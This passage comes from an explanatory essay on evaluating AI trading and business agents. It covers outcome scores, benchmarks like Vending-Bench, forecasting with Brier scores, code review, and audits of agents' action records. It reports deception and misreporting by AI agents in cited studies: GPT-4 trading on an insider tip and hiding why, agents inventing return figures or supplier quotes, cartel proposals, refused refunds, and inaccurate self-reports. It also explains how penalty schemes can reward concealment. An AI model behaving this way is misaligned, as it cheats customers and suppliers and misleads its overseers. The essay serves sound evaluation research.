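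EconSafeBench includes a small test of this kind. A competing market maker's quote has drifted above fair value, and the agent must decide whether to follow it or keep an independent price. When given only a performance goal, seven of the eight models never followed the quote, and Qwen2.5-7B followed it in 25% of cases. When asked to follow it, Qwen2.5-7B did so in 75% of cases, GPT-5.4-mini in 31% and o3-mini in 17%. These results are more reassuring than those of Fish and colleagues, but they come from single decisions. In a repeated market, high prices can develop from many small responses that don't individually look like collusion.

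*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) tested GPT-4 as the trading agent of a simulated company. The agent had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but when it received an inside tip about a profitable trade, it made the trade. It consistently hid the real reason from its manager.

The order itself would have scored well. If the shares had risen 20% in the following days while the market stayed flat, a score based on the return above the market would have counted all 20 percentage points as excellent stock selection. Text grading could fail as well, because a report that attributes the purchase to market trends reads like any other report.

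GPT-4 is out of date, and testing one model in one scenario does not establish how often agents behave this way. EconSafeBench tests newer models in a related scenario. An adviser's client mentions that a competitor quotes a higher return, and the agent must either state its own product's real past return or invent a better one. When nobody asked them to lie, the models gave a false figure in 31% to 71% of cases, including 52% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for GLM-5, the two safest models overall. When a user asked for the false figure, six of the eight models never gave it.

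The newer models are dishonest in only some situations. When they wrote monthly portfolio reports, where they could have played down poor results, the measured violation rate was at most 4%. The true rate may be somewhat higher because the LLM judge tended to miss violations of this type.

### Putting a price on violations

The evaluator can subtract a penalty from profit for every violation, so that an agent that breaks rules ranks below one that doesn't. This works well for some rules. For example, a program can check every order against a position limit and immediately deduct points or disqualify the agent. In a simulation, where the program has access to every order, it would miss almost no violations of that limit.

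Penalties become hard to set when the evaluator detects only some of the violations. If a violation earns $1,000 and the evaluator detects one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $10,000 to make the violation unprofitable on average. To set it correctly, the evaluator needs to know how many violations it misses, which is difficult to find out.

A high penalty also increases the reward for concealment. With a penalty of $15,000, the options are:

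| Conduct | Chance of detection | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | None | $0 |
| Breaks it openly | 10% | $1,000 - $1,500 = -$500 |
| Breaks it and hides it | 1% | $1,000 - $150 = +$850 |

An evaluator who selects agents by this score would choose the one that hides its violations. Raising the penalty above $100,000 would remove that agent's advantage, but only until an agent finds a way to evade detection even more often. A developer who trains agents on such a score risks teaching them to hide violations as well as to follow the rules.

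Rare penalties, like rare crashes, may not occur during the test. If breaking a rule adds 1% a month and carries a 2% monthly risk of a fine that costs half the account, a two-year test has a 62% chance of recording only the gains. The evaluator can avoid this by charging the expected penalty for each violation immediately rather than waiting for a fine, but that again requires detecting the violation.

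An evaluator can't detect insider trading from the order alone. An agent that buys 1,000 shares after reading the company's public accounts and one that buys them after an illegal tip submit the same order, pay the same price and earn the same return. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a record of the information each agent received before it bought.

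## Outcome scores outside trading: shops, paid work and forecasts

Much of the uncertainty in a trading score comes from price movements unrelated to the agent. A shop's profit depends more on the agent running it. An agent that buys a can of soda for $1 and sells it for $2 makes $1 regardless of how the stock market moves. An evaluator can therefore learn more about an agent from a year of such sales than from a year of trading returns, though the profit doesn't show how the agent got the $1 purchase price.

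### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, and customers sometimes demand refunds. The agent's score is its bank balance after one simulated year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

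The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A year of fees comes to $730, and an agent that does nothing runs out of money after 250 days.

The published score is an average over several runs, with a plus-or-minus figure for the spread. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515 ± $1,074, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 ± $1,181. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is 1.8 standard errors if the plus-or-minus figures are standard errors of the averages, and 4.1 if they are standard deviations between five runs. The two Claude models are statistically indistinguishable in both cases.

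An evaluator can make a simulated score less noisy by paying for more runs. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $104 in fees for the model GPT-6 Sol and $810 for Astra. Ten more simulated years of GPT-6 Sol would therefore cost about $1,000, without the ten-year wait needed to collect ten more years of stock returns. However, extra runs only average out the luck within the simulation. If the simulated suppliers are easier to bargain with than real ones, every run has the same error.

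The top scores are still well below what may be possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's balance.

Profit has exposed failures that would be easy to miss in the agents' emails. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on GPT-5.1, which trusted its suppliers too much. It paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks, and it once paid a supplier that had closed. A text grader who doesn't know the wholesale price has no reason to object to an email that politely accepts a price of $2.40. The best models find cheaper suppliers or keep negotiating, and they use their tools steadily throughout a year-long run of 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

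### Lies that raise the balance

Andon Labs also reads the agents' emails, notes and reasoning. The table sets some of its findings beside the balances.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods that it was never charged for, and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against other agents |
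| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

The lies could be profitable. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had asked for and been refused, and the competitor matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. A saving of 35 cents per can has the same effect on the bank balance whether the agent got it by hard bargaining or by lying.

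Detecting a lie requires the full record, because models often recall prices incorrectly. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number.

Refunds are a similar case. In the Arena version of the test, where several agents run machines at the same location, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails saved money and carried no clear penalty.

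Comparing different models' earnings cannot show how much lying earns, because models differ in many ways besides honesty. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and also earned less. The next model, Claude Fable 5, was deceptive again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how it invented a lower quote from a competing distributor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. The most profitable model of all, however, never lied. To measure what lying earns, an evaluator would have to run the same model with and without an effective ban on it. Astra and GPT-6 Sol finished within about $1,100 of each other, so a buyer who saw only their scores could not have guessed which one deceived its suppliers.

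### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs began a real version of the experiment, Project Vend, in mid-2025. A Claude agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for several weeks, choosing the stock and setting the prices. IntuitionLabs attributes the shop's early losses to a discount scheme and other errors. In examples from Anthropic's report, Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers.

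Most of these decisions would look courteous in a chat log. For example, when a customer asks for a discount, the agent kindly explains why it can offer one. A grader reading such replies one at a time might rate them as helpful, but the shop's account shows that it can't afford the discounts.

A real shop also has real customers, but its results still depend on who they are. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models and better tools had largely eliminated loss-making weeks at its own shops. The same month, a Claude agent ran a kiosk in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where journalists were testing it. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Customers who try to bankrupt a shop provide a useful security test, but the results are a poor guide to its profit in an ordinary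 office.

Real shops are also few. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies or companies close to the field. Each machine makes many sales, but those sales share a location, customers and often an agent, so the sample is closer to seven independent results than to thousands. People also helped the agents with restocking, for a fee.

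### Results that depend on the simulated buyers

An evaluator can simulate as many shops as they want, but the simulation's designer decides how the customers behave. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) use an error in their own experiment to show how much can depend on that decision.

One study simulated hotel room sales between two copies of an LLM, one playing the buyer and the other the seller, who can offer extras such as breakfast, a view or late checkout. Each buyer has hidden values for these items and an alternative outside the deal. The outcome measure is welfare, which is what the purchase is worth to the buyer, minus what it costs the seller to provide, minus the value of the buyer's alternative. The price cancels out because the buyer pays it and the seller receives it.

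The researchers tested two rules for such a marketplace. One stops sellers from asking about a buyer's budget or urgency, and the other stops them from forcing extras into the basic package. With both rules in force, welfare rose for all three sizes of the model Qwen2.5. But the researchers had also changed how offers worked. Without the rules, the seller offered one bundle, and the buyer could only take it or leave it. With the rules, the seller listed extras separately, and a program picked the best combination for the buyer.

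Suppose a room is worth $120 to a buyer and breakfast $5, and the seller charges $110 for the room and $20 for breakfast. A buyer who has to take both for $130 buys nothing, because together they are worth only $125. At the same prices, a buyer who can decline breakfast takes the room.

When Zhu and Chang gave every seller the same offer format and every buyer the same way of choosing, most of the benefit disappeared:

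| Model size (billions of parameters) | Gain from the rules, original setup | Gain from the rules, corrected setup | 95% interval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +87.4 | +7.2 | -8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 | +35.0 | -13.9 | -26.2 to -5.2 |
| 14 | +28.8 | +23.8 | -1.5 to 56.6 |

The correction changed the sellers' offers and the buyers' choices together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the buyers alone. Zhu and Chang stress that it also doesn't show the marketplace rules are useless. The models are small, and each of the 30 simulated buyers had only one conversation per condition. When the researchers repeated the conversations three times for the four buyers with the largest gains, the average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, an example of the same winner's curse that inflates the best of many trading results.

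They also checked whether the sellers were really pursuing profit. A seller with the ordinary self-interested prompt earned 57.5 per conversation, while one whose prompt emphasized profit more asked more intrusive questions and earned 33.8. With three buyers and two conversations each, this difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent behaves like a profit-maximizer just because it was prompted to.

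Replacing the LLM seller with simple programs gave a clearer result. The two rules lowered welfare by 24.5 when the program maximized profit, but raised it by 18.7 when the program forced unwanted extras on buyers. Buyers gained 44.0 in both cases, so a score that counted only their gains would have been the same whether the rules lowered or raised welfare.

Scores on Vending-Bench 2 also depend on its designer's choices. Andon Labs lists price, weather, season and day of the week among the influences on sales. If refusing a refund doesn't reduce later sales, the best policy in the simulation is to refuse every refund. In a real office, a customer who buys one drink a week at a $1 profit is worth more than a $3 refund within a month, and annoyed customers talk to their colleagues. The simulated balance can therefore measure success in the simulation exactly and still reward a habit that would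 damage a real shop.

### Paid work without a paying client

Benchmarks of freelance and professional work often report results in dollars or as the share of jobs done well enough to sell. Three of the best known grade the work in quite different ways, and none measures what a client paid the agent.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) contains 1,488 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that paid human freelancers a total of $1 million. In the coding jobs, the model changes a real app, and a program then tests the change by going through the steps a user would take. If every test passes, the model gets credit for the job's full price; otherwise it gets nothing. In the management jobs, the model picks one of several proposals and gets credit if the original manager chose the same one.

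SWE-Lancer is a reference check that gives more weight to jobs with higher prices. The known correct answers are the tests and the manager's choice. Clients once paid people these prices, but a client might refuse to pay for code that passes the tests if it is hard to maintain. At SWE-Lancer's release, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $403,000 of the $1 million. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed 81% of the coding jobs in the public part of the set.

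The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, covers 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The projects originally took professionals about 29 hours each on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. No client pays for the agent's work, so the score reflects the evaluators' judgement about an outcome rather than a realized outcome. The best agent at release, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects, but agents have improved a great deal since then.

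GDPval, the set of professional tasks that TraderBench used as a comparison for trading scores, also relies on judgement. Experts see a request and two pieces of work, one by a model and one by a person in the same occupation, and say which they prefer without knowing which is which. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Because the experts see finished documents, presentation can sway them as it sways other graders. When OpenAI released GDPval, it noted that Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy.

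| Benchmark | What earns credit | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Code that passes the tests, or the same choice as the original manager | Reference check |
| Remote Labor Index | Work that an evaluator thinks a client would accept | Judgement |
| GDPval | Work that an expert rates at least as good as a professional's | Judgement |

In the autumn of 2025, the best AI systems were reported to match professionals in nearly half of all comparisons and to be able to do 2.5% of freelance work. Both figures can be right, because whether AI can do paid work depends on the work and on what counts as done. The Remote Labor Index, which produced the 2.5% figure, has longer projects, many of which involve video or 3D models, and a client can't use an animation with one corrupted scene even if the rest is excellent.

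A true outcome score would track whether clients pay the agent, ask for corrections, and hire it again. These data could still mislead, because a client may pay for a flawed spreadsheet if the error is invisible until the next audit.

### Forecasts and the Brier score

Forecasts can provide far more results than shops or contracts. A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in a month, and each is settled by an event the forecaster usually can't influence.

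The standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains, the score is (0.7 - 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 - 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

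The squares give forecasters a reason to state what they really believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is

q × (1 - p)² + (1 - q) × p² = (p - q)² + q × (1 - q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p - q)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so reporting the true belief gives the best expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.24 by saying 60%, 0.28 by saying 80%, and 0.40 by saying 100%. Counting correct predictions wouldn't distinguish these answers, because all three predict that the event will happen.

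This holds only if forecasters care about their average score. In a contest with one prize, a forecaster of middling ability may have a better chance of winning by exaggerating their forecasts, just as a trader on a leaderboard may by gambling.

Yang and colleagues use the Brier score in Prophet Arena, the benchmark of prediction-market questions. They tested 23 models on 1,367 events and give detailed results for five of them:

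| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | $0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | $0.864 ± 0.052 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | $0.909 ± 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | $0.883 ± 0.053 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | $0.805 ± 0.040 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | $0.899 ± 0.043 |

The intervals are narrow enough to separate GPT-5 from Llama 4 Scout, but not from Grok 4. With only 100 events, GPT-5's margin of error would be about 0.022, and most of the comparisons would be inconclusive. Prophet Arena adds 20 events a day, so collecting all 1,367 takes about ten weeks. When a stock portfolio is tested for ten weeks, the 95% interval around its Sharpe ratio is nearly 9 wide.

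Forecasts do so much better because their errors are mostly independent. Three quarters of the events are in sports, and an upset in a basketball game hardly affects a tennis match, whereas most shares fall together when the market falls. The concentration in sports also limits what the score covers. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after rebalancing the topics, but someone who wants an agent to forecast interest rates should look at its record on economic questions, which are a much smaller sample.

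The questions have to be comparable as well. An outcome that is uncertain a week in advance may be nearly certain an hour before the event ends, so a forecaster who answers late gets a better score without being more skilled. Yang and colleagues exclude forecasts from the last three hours and compare the rest with the market price at the time. Several models beat the market when the event was far off. Closer to the end, market prices reflected breaking news faster than the models' forecasts did.

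### Accurate forecasts that lose money

Grok 4 has the second-best Brier score of the five models but only the fourth-best return. The intervals around the returns are wide, so its exact rank by return may be luck. But the two measures can disagree even with more data.

Prophet Arena calculates returns by betting $1 on every market. It buys the contract that the model considers cheaper relative to its chances, and each winning contract pays $1. Suppose a "yes" contract costs 90 cents and a "no" contract 10 cents, and the true chance of "yes" is 92%. (These figures are invented.)

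- Forecaster A says 89%. The forecast is only 3 points off, but it is below the market price, so the $1 buys ten "no" contracts. They pay $10 with a probability of 8%, an expected return of $0.80.
- Forecaster B says 99%. The forecast is 7 points off, but it is above the market price, so the $1 buys "yes" contracts with an expected return of 0.92 / 0.90, or about $1.02.

Forecaster A has the better expected Brier score but loses money, while forecaster B is less accurate but makes a profit. This happens because the Brier score measures how far a forecast is from the truth, whereas the return depends on whether the forecast is on the same side of the price as the truth.

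The rule also requires a bet on every market, even when the model's forecast is close to the price. A sensible bettor would skip most of them, so these returns probably understate what the forecasts could earn. Still, none of the five models broke even, and GPT-5 lost about 6 cents per dollar. Their average returns are negative, so their Sharpe ratios are also negative and can't be used to rank them. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the market returns of LLMs as promising.

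Even a good Brier score doesn't show that a model can forecast on its own, because the models see the current market price along with the news. A model that merely copied the price would score 0.187, better than four of the five. Scores from runs without the price are a better test of independent forecasting. For betting, returns are the more useful measure, because agreeing with the market earns nothing.

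### What makes an outcome informative

An outcome score is most useful when it is based on many independent results, the results arrive soon, they depend on little besides the agent's decisions, and the measure is close to what the user wants. Few tests have all four properties, and gaining one often means giving up another.

| Outcome | Independent results | Delay | Outside influence | Closeness to what the user wants |
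|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading account | Few, because holdings move together | Years, for a clear verdict | The whole market | Close, if the risk is visible |
| Vending-Bench 2 | As many runs as the evaluator pays for | Computing time only | The simulator's design | Uncertain, because the customers are simulated |
| A real office shop | About one per shop | Weeks or months | Customers, staff and location | Close, apart from how it treats people |
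| Prediction-market questions | Hundreds or thousands of events | Hours to months | Chance, which mostly averages out | Close for forecasting, less so for betting |

Collecting more results helps little if they measure the wrong thing. A thousand simulated years of selling soda would measure an agent's simulated balance very precisely, but might not show how the agent would treat a real customer. Results from a single real shop may measure exactly what its owner wants to know, but one customer who buys many metal cubes can determine the outcome.

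Many ordinary business tasks suit outcome scores better than trading does. For example, a company could let an agent buy its office supplies and compare each price with the usual one. If the savings vary from order to order with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 400 independent orders measure the average saving to within about 1 point. The company could have that result in a few months, and could also count late deliveries and supplier complaints. But if the agent gets its discounts by inventing quotes from competitors, the savings will still be real, and most suppliers won't know they have reason to complain.

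## What reading the decisions catches, and how it is combined with results

A good decision can have a bad result. Suppose an agent can bet $100 to win $100 on an event with a 60% chance of happening. The bet earns $20 on average, so it is worth taking, but it loses 40% of the time. An evaluator who only counts winnings needs about 100 such bets before the expected gain is two standard errors above zero, while one who knows the odds can approve the first bet by reading it.

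Nobody knows the odds in a market precisely. A reader can't tell from an order to buy a retailer's shares whether they have a 60% or a 45% chance of beating the market. Reading a decision is therefore most useful for questions that can be answered on the day it is made, such as whether the agent used the right figures and stayed within its limits.

### Knowing the result changes the grade

A grader who knows how a decision turned out tends to judge it by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in five studies with students, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one case, a physician decides on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants rated the decision higher when the man lived than when he died, even though the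 physician knew the same facts in both versions. Outcomes also affected ratings of gambles for money. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not count.

These participants knew the odds, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the result. Someone who grades a trading agent doesn't know the odds, so a loss is some evidence that the odds were poor. But the return already includes this evidence, so an evaluator who also lets it affect the text grade counts one lucky trade twice.

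Graders should therefore not see the result, and the surest way to prevent this is to grade the decisions before the result exists. *LiveTradeBench* judged the agents' ceasefire bets after the later prices were known. An LLM judge's training data may also contain the result if they cover the period.

### What a record of actions contains

An evaluator can read much more than the rationale. A full record contains every prompt, every tool call and its reply, every order, and what the broker did with it. Take the invented purchase of the retailer's shares, which was 2 percentage points ahead of the market after five days. The return would be the same in each of these cases:

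- The agent misread a quarterly loss as a profit, and the shares rose because of a takeover bid.
- The agent already had 8% of its money in the retailer, and the new order took the holding past a limit of 15%.
- The rationale cites a 12% rise in online sales, a figure that appears in no document the agent opened.
- The instructions require the agent to read the latest company filing before each purchase, but it never opened the filing.
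- The agent also sold put options on the shares, which will cost it a great deal if the price collapses.

A program can detect the broken limit, the unopened filing and the sold options, and it can search the documents for the sales figure. But someone has to read the quarterly report to discover that the profit was luck.

A good report can likewise come from a poor process. Tian and colleagues therefore scored the finished work of investment research agents separately from their execution, which includes choosing tools and recovering from errors. Two of the three agents each scored 81.9 out of 100 for execution, but 78.4 and 76.0 for their finished work.

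### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Software is a useful field for comparing an automatic score with a careful reading, because programs can test code and experienced developers can review it. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, has made this comparison twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluates an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then read 15 attempts and found none ready to use. Only four of them had passed the tests, a very small sample of successful code. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the hidden tests had missed. METR estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers took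 for a whole task.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four people who maintain the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under review than under the tests, with a standard error of 2.7.

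Reading code is a noisy way to grade it, since maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. The maintainers still found problems that the tests missed, including code that was hard to maintain. Such code causes no trouble on the day it passes, much as a sold option shows no loss before a crash. METR doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit on the models' ability, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review.

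Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from a pull request can be too strict because they were written to check one specific change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark used in METR's 2026 study "Flawed".

### A scorecard beside the Sharpe ratio

Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, scored both the returns and the decisions of trading agents. Five models each managed a simulated $1 million in large US stocks from June 2025 to June 2026, with a decision every two weeks. Each model ran in two versions. In the committee version, six agents with separate roles, such as analyst and risk officer, followed a fixed procedure. In the solo version, one agent chose its own steps. The researchers calculated five scores from the record:

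- Coherence is the average of two measures. One is the share of proposed trades whose direction fits the available signals, and the other is an LLM judge's grade for how well the portfolio follows from the agent's analysis.
- Acuity measures how much more closely the proposed trades follow useful signals, such as earnings surprises, than distracting ones.
- Composure is high if the agent keeps to its strategy and doesn't trade more when prices swing.
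- Discipline measures whether proposals respect the limits before the program corrects them.
- Reliability is the share of rounds completed, reduced for replies that the program could not read or that broke off.

A composite score averages the agent's percentile ranks on all five. The table shows five of the ten agents.

| Agent | Composite score | Sharpe ratio | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, committee | 72.9 | 2.99 | 0.99 |
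| Claude Haiku 4.5, committee | 71.0 | 3.21 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, committee | 47.4 | 2.31 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-235B, solo | 39.9 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B, committee | 30.7 | 9.82 | 0.19 |

The committee version of Qwen3 had by far the highest Sharpe ratio, but it completed only 5 of the 26 rounds. It kept calling the same analysis tools until it ran out of space for text. In seven attempts, it never finished more than 10 rounds.

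Without the failed Qwen3 agent, the composite score and the Sharpe ratio rank the other nine agents in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is partly because the committee version of every model except Qwen3 scored higher on both measures. Qu and Chen instead emphasize that the agent with the best composite score did not have the best Sharpe ratio. DeepSeek, which the paper calls "mid-pack" on the Sharpe ratio, was third of ten. Its ratio was 0.22 below Claude Haiku's, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of 0.42 across repeated runs of a single agent. The Qwen3 result was therefore the clearest error in the Sharpe ranking, and counting completed rounds would have exposed it.

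The scorecard also suggests that agents often don't follow their own analysis. On average, 58% of the proposed trades went in the direction of the signals, but the judge gave the portfolios only 2.1 points out of 5 for following from the analysis. Some of the mismatch arose because an optimizer and the position limits changed the portfolios before the judge saw them. A low grade also did not necessarily mean a poor result, since Claude Haiku's committee had the worst coherence of all ten agents but the best Sharpe ratio of those that finished.

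The record was more clearly useful in a second test, which ran newer models on live prices with simulated money. Over 18 trading days, the solo versions of Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax M3 left their portfolios unchanged in 9 and 8 rounds, respectively. The record showed that Gemini had used up its tool calls before it stated an allocation, and that MiniMax had sent an empty value where the program required a list. In both cases the program kept the old portfolio, which someone without the record might have mistaken for caution.

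The researchers then changed the program so that it repaired such replies or asked the model again, and neither model left its portfolio unchanged in the remaining six days. Several things changed at once and there was no control group, but the result strongly suggests that the models had not chosen to leave their portfolios unchanged earlier.

### Equal returns, different conduct

In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade cryptocurrencies and US stocks with pretend money for 30 days, deciding every four hours. In one version of the test, agents had to obey hard limits, including a cap on the share of money in one asset, and a program checked every decision. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 had similar gains, 5.77% and 5.74%, but their pass rates on the hard limits were 88% and 68%. GPT-5.4 often broke the cap on single assets. Such violations typically happened because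 a model accounted for the rule but miscalculated the position it would hold after the trade.

This comparison is more informative than a ranking by returns. One month of returns gives almost no evidence about which model trades better, but the same month includes up to 180 decisions per agent, each of which can be graded pass or fail.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked how rankings changed over the month. In the four specialized versions of the test, pairs of models swapped places 19 to 29 times when ranked by return, but at most 8 times when ranked by a score for the ability being tested, such as the use of tools or memory. The ability scores are therefore steadier but not necessarily more valid, since a ranking by the average length of the rationale would probably be steady too.

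*FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) audited ten models that traded cryptocurrencies with pretend money in the week from September 30, 2026. An agent could commit to a minimum share of cash or a maximum position, and a program checked the portfolio against that commitment after the round. The audit does not compare an agent's rationale with its orders, so it can't show whether agents follow the strategies they describe.

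The agents kept 94% of these commitments. They kept 98% in rounds without an order but only 63% in rounds with one. Most of this difference disappears when rounds with rejected orders are counted separately. The test's own risk control rejected many orders, and an agent that promises to hold 30% in cash after a sale will miss that target if the control blocks the sale, even if the agent hasn't forgotten its promise. Agents kept 37 of 131 commitments (28%) in rounds with a rejected order, and 139 of 150 (93%) in the other rounds with orders.

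The agents also had to report their cash, holdings and number of completed orders after each round. DeepSeek-V3.2 made valid decisions 99% of the time but filed accurate reports only 14% of the time. In one case, it gave the right cash and holdings but reported two completed orders when there had been none. Some models' reports failed because the program could not read their format, so a failed report isn't necessarily a false one. Accurate reporting also didn't ensure a profit, since in the one complete seven-day session, seven of the ten models reported without an error but all ten lost money.

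### When the explanation is not the cause

The main objection to reading an agent's decisions is that the stated rationale may not be what caused them, so a grader who rewards sound explanations may reward only the ability to write them. For example, a model can choose a stock because it appears first in a list and then write a paragraph about earnings. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models' written reasoning can be unfaithful in this way, and Qu and Chen see the gap between analysis and portfolio as the same problem in trading agents.

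This objection is serious for text grades but much less so for the record of actions. An order for 18% of the account exceeds a 15% limit whatever the agent wrote about it, and a rationale can't make up for a filing the agent never opened.

An evaluator can also test directly whether a stated reason affected a decision by changing one input and asking again. Suppose an agent says it bought a stock because of a headline about strong earnings. The evaluator sends the same prompt 100 times with that headline and 100 times with a neutral one in its place, because the agent's decision may vary even when the prompt doesn't. If the agent buys 60 times with the original headline and 20 times with the neutral one, the headline clearly mattered. If it buys 60 and 55 times, the difference is smaller than its standard error of 7 percentage points, and the headline probably had little effect. Wang's runs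 with missing or wrong headlines applied the same idea to whole portfolios.

Such a test needs no market result and no trust in the agent's rationale. But if a price jump in the prompt reflects the same news as the headline, removing the headline may not change the decision even though the news mattered. The test also can't show whether it was sensible for the agent to be influenced by a piece of information, only that it was.

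All of this requires a record that the agent and its developer can't change without being detected. The program should write it, not the agent. In CLQT, each round's record includes a hash, a short code calculated from that round's data and the round before. If someone later edits one round, the hashes no longer match. But a person who controls the whole record could still replace it and recalculate every hash without being detected, unless someone else keeps a copy.

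### Which instrument catches which failure

In the table, "late" means that the instrument reveals the failure only after a loss or over a long period.

| Failure | Text grade | Reference check | Record of actions | Raw return | Return adjusted for exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Miscalculated hedge | Partly | Yes | Partly | Late | Late |
| Order above a limit | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
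| Unreadable reply treated as a decision to hold | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Information from after the decision | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Too many trades | No | No | Yes | Late | Late |
| Risk of a rare, large loss | Partly | No | Yes | Late | Late |
| Market gain mistaken for skill | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Poor choice of stocks | No | No | No | No | Late |
| Rationale that did not drive the decision | No | No | With altered inputs | No | No |

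The record of actions covers the most rows, but it can't show what the model remembers from training or whether the agent picks good stocks, which is what an investor pays for. Only the adjusted return measures stock picking, and it needs years of data.

### One agent from start to finish

In a hypothetical test, an agent trades 50 large US stocks once a week and may put at most 10% of its money in any one of them. The evaluator replays a year of stored prices and headlines, all from after the model's training cutoff.

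The evaluator checks that the record is complete before calculating any score. Tian and colleagues likewise postpone scoring if the task, the reference data or the record of the agent's work is missing or doesn't match. All 52 rounds are present here. If the agent had finished only five, as Qwen3's committee did, the evaluation would end there.

The evaluator next checks for rule violations and look-ahead, each graded pass or fail. A program finds no order above the limit, but it finds that three prompts included headlines published after the decision. The evaluator therefore discards the agent's 31% gain, corrects the time stamps and runs the year again, and this time the agent passes. The evaluator also sets a return target that the agent can't reach within its limits, because most agents in EconSafeBench kept to their limits until the target became impossible.

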